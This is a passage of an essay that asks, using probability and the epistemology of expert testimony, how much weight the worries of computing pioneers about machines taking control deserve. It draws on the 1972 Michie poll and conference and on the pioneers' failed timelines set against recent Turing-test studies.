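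| One worried pioneer | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Four who copied one another | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Four who partly influenced one another (2, then 1.2 for each of the others) | about 3.5 | 3.5 to 9 | 28% |
| Four independent pioneers | 16 | 16 to 9 | 64% |

The calculation therefore gives 18 percent or 64 percent for the same four men, depending on how they formed their opinions. It also assumes that nobody chose them because they were worried.

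The result about copying comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. We can split the probability that guru and follower agree into two factors, where the upright bar means "given":

P(both believe it | true) = P(guru believes it | true) × P(follower believes it | guru believes it, true)

We do the same for the case where the claim is false, then divide the first result by the second. The combined ratio is the guru's own ratio times the follower's. A slavish follower is certain to agree in either case, so his ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. Goldman adds that the ratio is also 1 for a less slavish follower who agrees 40 percent of the time whether the guru is right or wrong. A follower's agreement counts only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.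 Goldman makes the same point about rumours, since hearing one from a fourth person doesn't help if all four got it from the same place. Similarly, websites that repeat Turing's sentence add no evidence beyond the sentence itself.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady says that the rule isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement might matter if he chose his guru carefully, after watching several at work. His choice is then some evidence about the guru, even if he has never examined the doctrine himself. In Goldman's terms, he is more likely to agree with a guru who is right than with one who is wrong, so his ratio is above 1.

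### How independent were Turing, Good and Wiener?

Goldman describes two ways in which a second person's agreement can add evidence for a belief. The second person may have reached the belief independently, as a separate eyewitness would. Or he may have listened to the first person's reasons, looked for objections the first hadn't considered, and agreed once he had answered them.

Good probably belongs in the second group. He had worked with Turing long before either man published on the subject, and he wrote about an "explosion" eight years after Turing's broadcasts. He could easily have picked up the idea from Turing, though that doesn't prove he did. But the idea that made Good famous, that a machine could design a better machine, doesn't appear in either broadcast. He also raised and answered his own objection about the selfish machine. He did much more than repeat Turing, so his opinion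 deserves some weight on top of Turing's, though less than the opinion of someone who had no connection to Turing.

Wiener looks more independent. He wrote his alarmed essay in 1949, before Turing's broadcasts, and Turing can hardly have learned of the danger from it, since no newspaper had printed it. Wiener also reasoned differently, worrying about feedback, speed and badly described goals, whereas Turing thought about machines that learn and then surpass us.

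However, both men cite Butler. Goldman warns novices that people in the same intellectual field very often share some influence, even if neither has influenced the other. If Turing and Wiener both worried because they had read his novel *Erewhon*, their opinions should count as one. I don't think anyone can measure how much of their worry came from Butler. Wiener seems unlikely to have needed him to see what was wrong with the bottle factory, but Turing's remark about control seems rather more likely to owe him something.

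These men also agreed on less than a list of their names suggests. We can multiply the ratios only if the witnesses testify to the same claim, and the more separately these men reasoned, the less their conclusions match. Turing expected machines to take control, Good in 1965 wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine soon, and Wiener thought people were more likely to hand over control than to lose it in a robot uprising. All three would have accepted the weaker claim that people might build machines they could not correct in time. If Turing and Wiener each have the invented ratio of 2 on that claim, and Good has 1.3, the reader's 10 percent becomes 37 percent. With three fully independent witnesses, each with a ratio of 2, it would become 47 percent.

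### When the argument makes the name redundant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom PauseAI quotes on the same page as Turing, argued in 2007 that a person's authority stops mattering once we know his argument. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising assertion about rocks, it's sensible to believe the geologist and doubt the boy. But if both then produce equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist has at best a small advantage left. Now suppose two people make surprising claims about physics, one with a convincing argument and the other with a bad argument that he says is the best anyone could give. Learning that both are physicists, or that both are clowns, doesn't change how much more we should believe the first.

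Yudkowsky explained this asymmetry with a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe the claim. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists. Someone who already has the argument doesn't need the sign:

P(true | argument, expert believes it) = P(true | argument)

Statisticians call this screening off, and his example is a garden sprinkler. It runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time. If we know only that it's night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 percent. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it's also night doesn't change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

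He thought authority always keeps some weight. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and judging a step in an argument can take decades of experience. He wrote that he would trust the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes on probability slightly more than himself, even if both said exactly the same thing. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes.

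The economist Robin Hanson objected that full technical cases are rare outside a few fields, and that people often present only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people rely too heavily on authority even where they can partly judge the argument. Others took Hanson's point further. One wrote that few people can put all their evidence into words, so a reader would be foolish to ignore expertise even when the argument is unusually well documented. In the causal chain, this adds a second path from the truth to the expert's belief, through things he knows but can't say. His authority remains evidence to the extent that those things make his belief more likely to be true.

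How much a pioneer's name adds therefore depends on how much of his reasoning he left unstated. Good wrote out his argument for an intelligence explosion nearly in full, so his name adds little to it. Wiener explained why a fast machine with a mistaken goal is dangerous, and his decades of work on control may have given him a sense of how often such systems misbehave that he never fully wrote down. Turing left the most unstated about machines taking control, so his claim relies most on his name. He may not have had time to give his reasons on the radio, but he returned to the subject for years and had plenty of chances to publish a worked-out argument for that step if he had one. An authority's opinion should also count for less when the argument he does give has a hole in it.

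Yudkowsky's rule covers only readers who can follow the argument. For anyone else, he conceded, a technical case is just impressive noise, and the speaker's standing matters a great deal. Goldman separates statements that a novice can't understand from those he understands but can't check. Good's claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity belongs to neither group, since anyone can see that it is true. But his argument also requires each better machine to find the next improvement without the work becoming too hard. Lay readers can understand that claim but can't check it. Usually they could rely on an expert's judgement, but Good couldn't check it in 1965 either. Nobody had built a machine that improved its own design, so his view was an educated guess.

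### Is expert opinion worth anything?

Some philosophers doubt that an expert's word is worth much even within the expert's own field. The logicians Irving Copi and Carl Cohen wrote in their textbook that it is not a fallacy to rest a conclusion on an expert's judgement. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, quotes them and disagrees. He argues that an expert's word is a strong reason only if it makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that research on expertise shows it doesn't. He limits this to cases in which the expert's word is our only reason. If we have the evidence itself, he says, we can rely on it directly, which is close to Yudkowsky's point.

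Mizrahi's main evidence is a long study by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists. Their predictions were only slightly better than chance and much worse than those of simple decision procedures. He also cites research by Robyn Dawes in which clinical psychologists got no better results from therapy than non-experts did. In another study, senior doctors were no better than interns at predicting what care elderly patients would want at the end of life, although the senior doctors had spent much more time with them. He also cites a compilation in which about two-thirds of the findings in top medical journals fail within a few years. He argues that nobody would trust a watch that is right 55 percent of the time, so we shouldn't trust an expert who does no better.

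In a later paper, *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi considered whether experts might deserve trust because they are less biased than the rest of us. He found that judges and doctors are prone to many of the same biases. Even professional philosophers give different moral verdicts on the same hypothetical cases when the order changes.

Douglas Walton, who studied forms of argument, objected that Mizrahi had left out the other premises of the appeal to expertise, such as the requirement that the claim fall within the expert's field. Mizrahi answered that every version still assumes that an expert's judgement is evidence. Seidel (2014), in *From Reasonably Scrutinizing Authorities To Scepticism*, accepted that a source must be reliable to deserve trust, but denied that experts are unreliable and accused Mizrahi of radical scepticism about expertise. Mizrahi replied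 that we should accept expert opinion only if it is significantly likelier to be true than a layman's, and that the studies show it isn't. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, thought that the two were partly arguing about different things. He agreed with Mizrahi that experts' predictions are unreliable, and with Seidel that this doesn't discredit expert opinion in general.

Hinton's verdict seems right, because some of Mizrahi's evidence doesn't support his conclusion. He reports that doctors have a 1 in 12 chance of making a seriously harmful misdiagnosis. That is alarming, but nobody could avoid such errors 11 times out of 12 by guessing. In *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* (2019), a reply to another critic, Mizrahi argues that a novice who guesses has an even chance of being right, so an expert who only matches novices does no better than chance. That holds for questions with two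 equally likely answers, but Goldman points out that a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and a novice guessing among those would almost never be right.

The odds rule also shows why a poor source can still provide useful evidence. An expert who is right 55 percent of the time, whether a claim is true or false, has a likelihood ratio of 55 to 45, or about 1.2. That expert's endorsement would raise a reader's probability for the claim from 10 percent to 12 percent. If four such experts independently endorsed it, the probability would rise to 20 percent.

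Hinton's concession weakens the pioneers' opinions as evidence more than it weakens doctors' opinions. Turing and Good were predicting, decades ahead, what machines that didn't yet exist would do. Experts predict badly even on familiar subjects over short periods, so the ratio of 2 in the invented example may be too high.

Botting, the critic Mizrahi was answering in 2019, argues in *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know* (2018) that an expert's testimony can't justify a firmer attitude in the listener than the expert holds. Turing thought the danger was remote, though not astronomically so, and allowed a thousand years for it. His testimony alone therefore can't justify a confident belief that machines will take over this century. Several independent experts might together justify more confidence than any one of them has, but shortening a quotation from Turing can't justify more confidence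 than he had.

### Was a founder an expert on the danger?

Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them on new questions. Turing, Wiener and Good qualify on the subjects they worked in. But nobody had a large stock of true beliefs about how very capable machines behave, because no such machines existed to study. Founding a field gives someone no special knowledge of what others will do with it fifty years later, just as the inventors of the car engine had none about traffic or suburbs.

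Some of the founders' warnings are closer to their own fields than others. Wiener spent his career studying how systems stay on course and how they go wrong, so his warning about machines that act too fast for anyone to correct them is within his expertise, but his forecasts about unemployment are not. Turing's claim that machines could learn falls within his field, while his remark about control concerns politics as much as computing. Good's fear in 1998 that international competition would keep people from stopping the machines is almost entirely about politics, on which a statistician speaks as an intelligent citizen rather than an expert.

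Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree, and one is how they argue. Even a listener who can't judge the details may notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, though he could mistake polish for knowledge. Wiener and Samuel argued in print in 1960, and a reader can check whether each man answered the other's points.

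Campaigners rely most on credentials, which Goldman treats as reports by other experts that someone has mastered a subject. The title "Father of Computer Science" reflects computer scientists' admiration for Turing's work on computing, not their judgment of his views on Samuel Butler's idea that machines might take control.

Goldman also tells novices to look at what an expert stands to gain. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The worried pioneers do fairly well on this test. Nobody was paying them to be afraid, and Turing and Good mentioned the danger while urging people to go ahead with the work, which doesn't suggest that they were exaggerating it to stop the research. Goldman also warns of biases that run through a whole discipline,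 which are harder to spot. People who found a field have a motive to think it very important, and they can find the idea that their machines might rule the world almost as flattering as the idea of saving it.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice in 2000 couldn't tell whether an astronomer was right to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can see that he has special knowledge. This test doesn't work for the loss of control over machines, because by the time everyone could see that Turing was right, his warning would be useless. The best anyone can do is check the pioneers' other forecasts.

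The remaining test is agreement among experts. To apply it, a novice needs to know what all of them thought, including the less famous ones. Goldman thinks a few reliable people who reached their views separately can outweigh a larger group that follows one leader, which is why he wouldn't side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

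## How many of the pioneers were worried?

Campaigners looked for computing pioneers who had sounded alarmed about machines, and quoted those they found, including Turing, Wiener and Good. Choosing which opinions to report according to their content is called selective sampling, and it is a serious objection to treating the quotations as testimony.

Muehlhauser at least made clear that his timeline lists only the worried side's ideas, so Arthur Samuel could not have appeared on it however distinguished he was. Sceptics select too. Pessimists Archive set Samuel against Wiener because Samuel was calm, and the online list of failed forecasts includes Good because he got a date wrong. Such a collection can be accurate in every line and still not show what the founders in general thought.

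### Three names from a hat, and three from a search

Suppose there were 67 founders, the number in a real 1972 poll. Suppose 40 of them (about 60 percent) would have worried if the danger is real, and 27 (about 40 percent) would have worried if it isn't. These percentages are invented. They allow for founders who worried only because of a novel they had read, and for others who missed a real danger because they never thought about it.

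If a reader draws one founder's name at random and he turns out to be worried, the likelihood ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5. That raises a 10 percent starting probability that the danger is real to about 14 percent. Three random names, all worried, would be better evidence, because that would happen about 21 percent of the time if the danger is real and only about 6 percent if it isn't.

A campaigner instead reads what the founders wrote until he has three quotations that express worry. There are 40 worried founders to find if the danger is real and 27 if it isn't, so he succeeds either way. After seeing his quotations, the reader should still put the probability that the danger is real at 10 percent.

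| How the reader came by the worried founders | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name at random | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Three names at random, all worried | 21% | 6% | 3.4 | 27% |
| A search of all 67 for three worried ones | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The random draw and the search could produce the same three quotations, but if there were no danger, the search would be more likely to produce them. The number of founders the campaigner read before finding three who worried is also weak evidence, since he would have to read about five if 40 founders in the field were worried and about seven if 27 were. A page of quotations rarely includes that number.

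Searching for worried pioneers provides only slight evidence, because the search would have failed if nobody in the field had ever worried. But a sceptic who looks for three pioneers who dismissed such worries will find them just as reliably and learn just as little.

The campaigner might reply that he chose the greatest founders, not just any three who suited his argument. That would be a good answer if somebody had listed the great founders before looking up their opinions. Turing and Wiener would be on such a list, though Good might well not be. It would surely also include Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that many people regard as the start of AI research.

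### The poll of 1972

A better method is to poll people who were not selected for their views on the question, and one poll from the founders' own era comes close. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), an article in *Nature*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to," the field of machine intelligence. Donald Michie directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University and had been a close friend of Good's when both were codebreakers at Bletchley Park. He thought that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting what intelligent machines would do to society, so the most anyone could do was record samples of opinion.

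One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". In answer to another question, most respondents thought that success in the field would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

These answers came from people whose best robots could stack rings on pegs or assemble a car's water pump. About half of those who answered would not dismiss the risk, even though they had seen no machine that could take control from people.

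In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) knew of no survey about human-level AI in the three decades after Michie's. Nearly all the other early predictions she had collected were public statements. The difference matters because, as a reader of her article explained, people who expect AI soon talk about it more and get more press attention. The same is probably true of people who expect it to be dangerous. Michie's survey included people who would never have written an article or given an interview on the subject, so it recorded opinions that a page of quotations leaves out.

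However, AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a research project that studies forecasts of AI, notes that Michie wrote little about the poll's method and that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found that Michie had given the same questionnaire to the guests at a conference he organised in June 1972, on the first day and again on the last, before it went to the 67. So the questions were almost certainly his, and he probably ran the poll.

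It is still unclear how Michie chose the 67 respondents. For the conference he invited mostly friends and colleagues from a few leading universities and companies. If he sent the questionnaire to a similar circle, the respondents may have thought more about the dangers of AI than other researchers did, since Michie organised conferences on the subject. But they also had reasons to play the danger down. The British government had commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research, and his report, submitted in 1972, was about to turn funding away from work like Michie's. Saying that AI might end in machines ruling the world could have made the field harder to defend.

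Michie also didn't say how many people skipped the question, which could matter a lot. Suppose only 40 of the 67 answered and 20 of them saw more than a negligible risk. If the other 27 skipped the question because they thought it was silly, about 30 percent of the whole group saw a risk. If those 27 all saw a risk but preferred not to put it in writing, the figure is about 70 percent. Grace gives the number of respondents as 63. If all 63 answered this question and half saw a risk, the range shrinks to between 47 and 53 percent. But her figure may include only those who gave a date, since she was interested in when people expected human-level machines.

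Michie gave rough proportions and no counts. AI Impacts thinks that a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) comes from the same poll. That paper also contains a separate study, in which AI experts estimated when various products would arrive and judged whether they were desirable. Grace discovered that somebody compiling early forecasts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had apparently mistaken the table for a second poll and entered it as one. The mistake is easy to make, and anyone who repeated it would believe that two groups of experts had agreed when there was only one.

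The wording is also crude, since Michie mentions only three answers, with nothing between "negligible" and "substantial". It's hard to guess which answer Turing would have chosen for a danger he thought remote. Someone could also expect machines to take charge and not mind very much, as Good might have done in 1962. "Worried" is therefore a loose description of the half who didn't choose "negligible". Some of them probably expected machines to enrich human culture too, since most respondents did.

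### What the worried did about it

Michie's conference ran from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, a Rockefeller Foundation centre on Lake Como. Powell, who worked from its archives, lists ten participants. Nine came from machine intelligence research or related industries, and the tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, attended as a "lay assessor". The reading included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine and a critical essay by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became the field's best-known internal critic.

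According to an outline by one participant, Cordell Green of Stanford, the group discussed several dangers, including losing freedom by handing decisions to machines, and losing control because nobody could understand complex systems any more. They also worried about networks that ran cities without regard for human values, computers as aids for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. In *Nature*, Michie described how engineers might join up the networks that controlled a city's electricity, sewage, traffic, police and banks, and later add programs that could plan and decide for themselves. City dwellers might then come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. Wiener feared a similar handover of control.

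The countermeasures were mostly technical, such as auditing programs, building programs that could understand other programs, and teaching users how intelligent systems worked. At the end, the participants signed a joint conclusion in which they acknowledged that computer science already had important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The conclusion did not commit them to any action. McCarthy had told the meeting that it was "too early to speculate".

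Powell thinks the participants were disingenuous in claiming that it was too early to speculate, since they speculated for five days and filled in forecasts at the start and end of the meeting. She suggests that they put off acting partly because threats to their funding made them cautious, and partly because some of them trusted AI to solve the problems it caused. McCarthy, for example, planned to tell the meeting that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better. As for the funding, Michie's early letters to the Rockefeller Foundation dealt only with threats from AI, and his original title referred to the "social responsibility" of researchers. By the time of the meeting, with Lighthill's report on its way, the title referred to "social implications" and the group was also listing benefits.

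Her argument against the excuse is strong, but her argument about the motive is weaker. She shows that the agenda changed while Michie's funding was in danger, but not that the threat to his funding caused the change, and she presents the link as a possibility. There is also a simpler reason for doing nothing. Nearly everyone in Michie's poll thought human-level machines were at least twenty years away, and nobody in 1972 could have tested a safeguard on a machine that did not exist, so researchers could sincerely believe in the danger without yet knowing what to do about it.

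What people did afterwards is better evidence of their worry than the questionnaire. Michie asked for money for a two-year study and tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but he couldn't get enough funding or participants. Balfour told him that the other members of the group seemed to offer "rather little support". People worried enough to change their own plans might be expected to answer a letter about the risk. Ticking a box takes little effort, so a questionnaire picks up opinions that people hold too lightly to act on. Michie did act on his concern, so a reader could reasonably give it more weight than an anonymous respondent's.

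### People who belong in both columns

Counting worried and unworried founders assumes that each belongs on one side. Michie organised the conference and spent years trying to repeat it. In 1976 he also wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, professing his faith that reason and technology are, on balance, forces for good. An advocate could quote him on city dwellers losing control of their systems, and a sceptic could quote the review. Both quotations would be accurate, but neither would convey his view that the research should go ahead and that somebody should be working on the dangers.

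McCarthy is harder to classify as worried or unworried, because he went to a meeting about threats from his own research but advised waiting. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote in a book on AI that he had refused to join the meeting because he thought speculation premature. Powell found from the records that he was there as an expert speaker. Boden had his opinion about right but took it to mean that he stayed away, which made him seem more dismissive than he was. Writers are likely to make errors like this when they have already decided whether someone was worried.

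Good also belongs in both columns, depending on the year. Nobody has made a count of the founders' opinions, which would need a date for each opinion and more than two columns.

### What the silence of the rest means

Most founders left no famous remark about machines taking control, and Bostrom (2014) treats their silence as a scandal in *Superintelligence*. Just after quoting Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, he writes that AI's pioneers mostly did not contemplate machines more intelligent than people. He adds that most did not accept that their work might involve risk, and that they gave "no lip service—let alone serious thought" to any safety concern. Bostrom is worried about AI himself and would gain from claiming the founders as allies, which makes his account more credible. By his account, Good was the exception, and the founders' views as a group are not evidence of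 the danger.

The pioneers did pay lip service to the risk. Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, both founders of AI research, contributed to a 1964 volume on computing's effect on society. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good proposed an association in 1970 to study the implications of machine superintelligence. The Serbelloni meeting spent five days on the subject. In Michie's poll, about half of those who answered thought the risk of takeover was more than negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field did not accept there could be any risk.

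But Bostrom is nearer the truth about the 1950s. The passage he quotes from the Dartmouth workshop proposal includes machines that "improve themselves", the main ingredient of Good's intelligence explosion, but doesn't mention danger. He is also right about serious thought, if that means sustained work on how to keep such machines under control, which the Serbelloni group postponed.

So a field could publish very little about a danger that many of its members acknowledged on a questionnaire, which would make silence in print poor evidence of what people thought. Using the invented figures from before, suppose that only one worried founder in ten published his worry and that no unworried founder published one. A founder picked at random would then be silent 94 percent of the time if the danger is real and 96 percent of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so his silence should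 hardly change anyone's view of whether the danger is real.

A question posted on an internet forum, *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, offers three possible explanations for the founders' apparent silence. They may have published on the subject without later readers knowing it, they may have privately known that powerful AI was a long way off, or the risk may be so counter-intuitive that it took another sixty years of thinking to see. None of these implies that the founders had considered the danger and concluded it wasn't real.

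Good supplies another explanation. In 1962 he wrote that, at the time of Turing's 1950 paper, "the majority of scientists" had denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. He put this down to "biological induction", presumably the habit of reasoning that only living things had ever been intelligent. This is one man's impression, and it concerns scientists in general. Still, a scientist who thought thinking machines impossible had no reason to worry about what they would do, so his calm is not reassuring. Counting him among the unworried founders mistakes his doubt that the machines could exist, which has turned out to be too pessimistic, for a belief that they would be safe.

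The founders who most help a sceptic's case are those who believed in very capable machines and still thought the risk negligible. The people who called the risk negligible in 1972 fit this better than the scientists Good described, because they worked in or near the field and most expected it to reach its goal eventually. Michie didn't report their reasons.

### Half a field

The poll is stronger evidence than any quotation for claim (a), that the worry is neither new nor confined to cranks. A quotation shows that one able man had the thought, and an opponent can call him eccentric, but it's much harder to say that of roughly half the computer scientists who answered Michie's question. Even if only 40 of the 67 answered and everyone else thought the idea absurd, about twenty people in the field did not.

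Claim (b), that the worry is probably right because able people held it, has much less support, because about as many able people thought the risk negligible. The founders of AI disagreed, so it is wrong to say that as a group they warned us or that they saw no danger. The worked example uses invented figures, in which 60 percent would worry if the danger is real and 40 percent if it isn't. On those figures, an even split is equally likely either way, so the reader's estimate should stay at 10 percent.

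That result depends on the figures. If readers had assumed that hardly any computer scientists would take takeover seriously unless the idea had some merit, they should treat half of them doing so as stronger evidence. But the respondents worked in a small field and some had probably read Good, so their views were far from independent.

Judging by the poll, Turing, Wiener and Good belonged to either a large worried minority or a bare majority of their profession, and others in it thought the risk negligible. Quoting Turing adds to the evidence from the poll only if he was a better judge of the risk than the colleagues who thought it negligible.

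## Do the pioneers' failed timelines discredit their worries?

Turing, Good and several other founders predicted when machines would reach certain abilities, and most of their dates have passed. A critic can fairly ask why anyone should trust their views on where machines would lead if they couldn't predict when those machines would arrive. Goldman recommends that novices check an expert's track record. Nobody can yet check Turing's view of who would end up in control, but anyone can check his predictions for the year 2000.

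### The forecasts and how they turned out

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing made the most exact forecast of the period. It was about the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people could programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He offered both as conjectures, and argued that conjectures do no harm as long as nobody confuses them with proved facts.

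According to *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, the 70 percent applies only to Turing's prediction for about 2000. Many people mistake it for the pass mark of the Turing test, as the game is now known. His criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong as often as they are when a man in the same game pretends to be a woman, which is harder than fooling them three times in ten. So he hadn't necessarily changed his mind when he said on the BBC in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed (quoted in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025).

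Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics found beautiful. Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that Simon still stood by this prediction. A computer first won a match against a reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

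Burck also reported that Minsky expected the computer to be smarter than people "in many ways" within thirty years. That forecast is too vague to fail, since even an adding machine is smarter than people in one way. Minsky was more specific about conversation, saying that we might have a machine we could talk to reasonably in ten years, in five if people worked hard, or never if they loafed. Arthur Samuel, the sceptic in the same article, thought that in twenty years or so businessmen might be able to discuss their problems with computers almost as they did with other employees.

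Good gave four different dates in eleven years. In a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making body, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes all four in their original wording. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he expected the explosion in 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not by 2000, and in 1970 he put it at 1994, give or take ten years.

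In his 1972 poll, Michie also asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of a human adult. Of those who answered, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50 (the figures are rounded).

| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators at most 70% right after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; came true about 25 years late |
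| Turing, 1952: no machine passes his test for at least 100 years | 2052 or later | Open, or already too cautious |
| Simon, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Good, 1962: an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, reported in 1964: smarter than people in many ways | 1994 | Too vague to score |
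| Samuel, reported in 1964: businessmen talk problems over with computers | About 1984 | Missed by roughly 40 years |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Poll, 1972: adult human level, 27% of answers | By 1992 | Missed |
| Poll, 1972: the same, 32% of answers | 1992–2022 | Missed |
| Poll, 1972: the same, 42% of answers | After 2022 | Open |

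Two famous forecasts are missing from the table because they are poor evidence of what the pioneers thought. One comes from a 1970 article in *Life*, in which Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a rebuttal. Darrach also called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation still circulates as an example of early hype.

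The other is Simon's remark in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks critics exaggerate it, because Simon went on to list jobs that people would keep. But Simon said they would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, which is compatible with machines being able to do all of them. The list is therefore a weaker defense of Simon than Muehlhauser thinks, though it does include some kinds of problem-solving, which suggests that Simon didn't mean "any work" literally.

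### Has a machine done what Turing predicted?

No machine met Turing's forecast by 2000. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest held from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal for fooling half the judges in the three-player game, and no entrant won it. In 2014 the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the Turing test. But they had treated his forecast as the pass mark, and the judges may well have forgiven a foreign child's odd answers.

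Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, produced much better evidence in 2025. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the human. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen told some of the machines to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

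With that persona, GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73 percent of its games and LLaMa in 56 percent, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 24 percent of 147 games with people recruited online, and in 31 percent of 107 games with students. Turing had predicted that they would be right no more than 70 percent of the time. The machines did much worse without the persona, but this hardly matters to his forecast, which was about what people could programme a computer to do. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 19 May 2026, according to GeekWeek's Polish report *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga*.

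Temtsin and colleagues, including Diane Proudfoot, deny that any machine has passed the Turing test. They object that five minutes is too little time for an interrogator to hold two conversations, that a young, informal persona lowers expectations, and that nobody can supervise people playing at home. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to fifteen minutes and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, interrogators were right 41 percent of the time about GPT-5 and 44 percent about LLaMa. Both machines still did better than chance, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4.5 had.

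Temtsin and colleagues then ran the game in a laboratory with no time limit. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's own criterion. Interrogators spotted it in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. In the version where a man pretends to be a woman, they were right in only 16 of 37 games (43 percent) and took about 24 minutes.

That experiment doesn't overturn the earlier one, though. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and it was instructed to pose as a student at the interrogators' own university while answering in formal language, which is an odd way to impersonate a student. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits explain the earlier successes, but in their data the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. Interrogators made only one mistake in 37 games against the machine, however, so the data could hardly have revealed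 such an effect.

In *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Bernardo Gonçalves argues that Turing meant the imitation game as a thought experiment, since he kept changing the players, and that his end-of-century prediction was partly propaganda for research on learning machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) dates the fashion for practical contests to the 1990s. Gonçalves still thinks that today's systems pass in the sense that matters, because they learn from experience and don't rely on prepared tricks. He may be right about the test, but the forecast gave a percentage, a time limit and a date, so it can be right or wrong whatever Turing wanted the game for. If Turing was partly advertising, both the forecast and its failure are weaker evidence of his judgement.

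Later tests have had mixed results. In May 2026, 36 people in Finland put written questions in Finnish to a person and an OpenAI model, both hidden, and *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the model passed. Machines that speak aloud do much worse. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real English speakers to be human 87 percent of the time and the best speech system 38 percent. The spoken results don't count against Turing's forecast, because he had insisted on typed answers to keep tone of voice from helping the interrogator.

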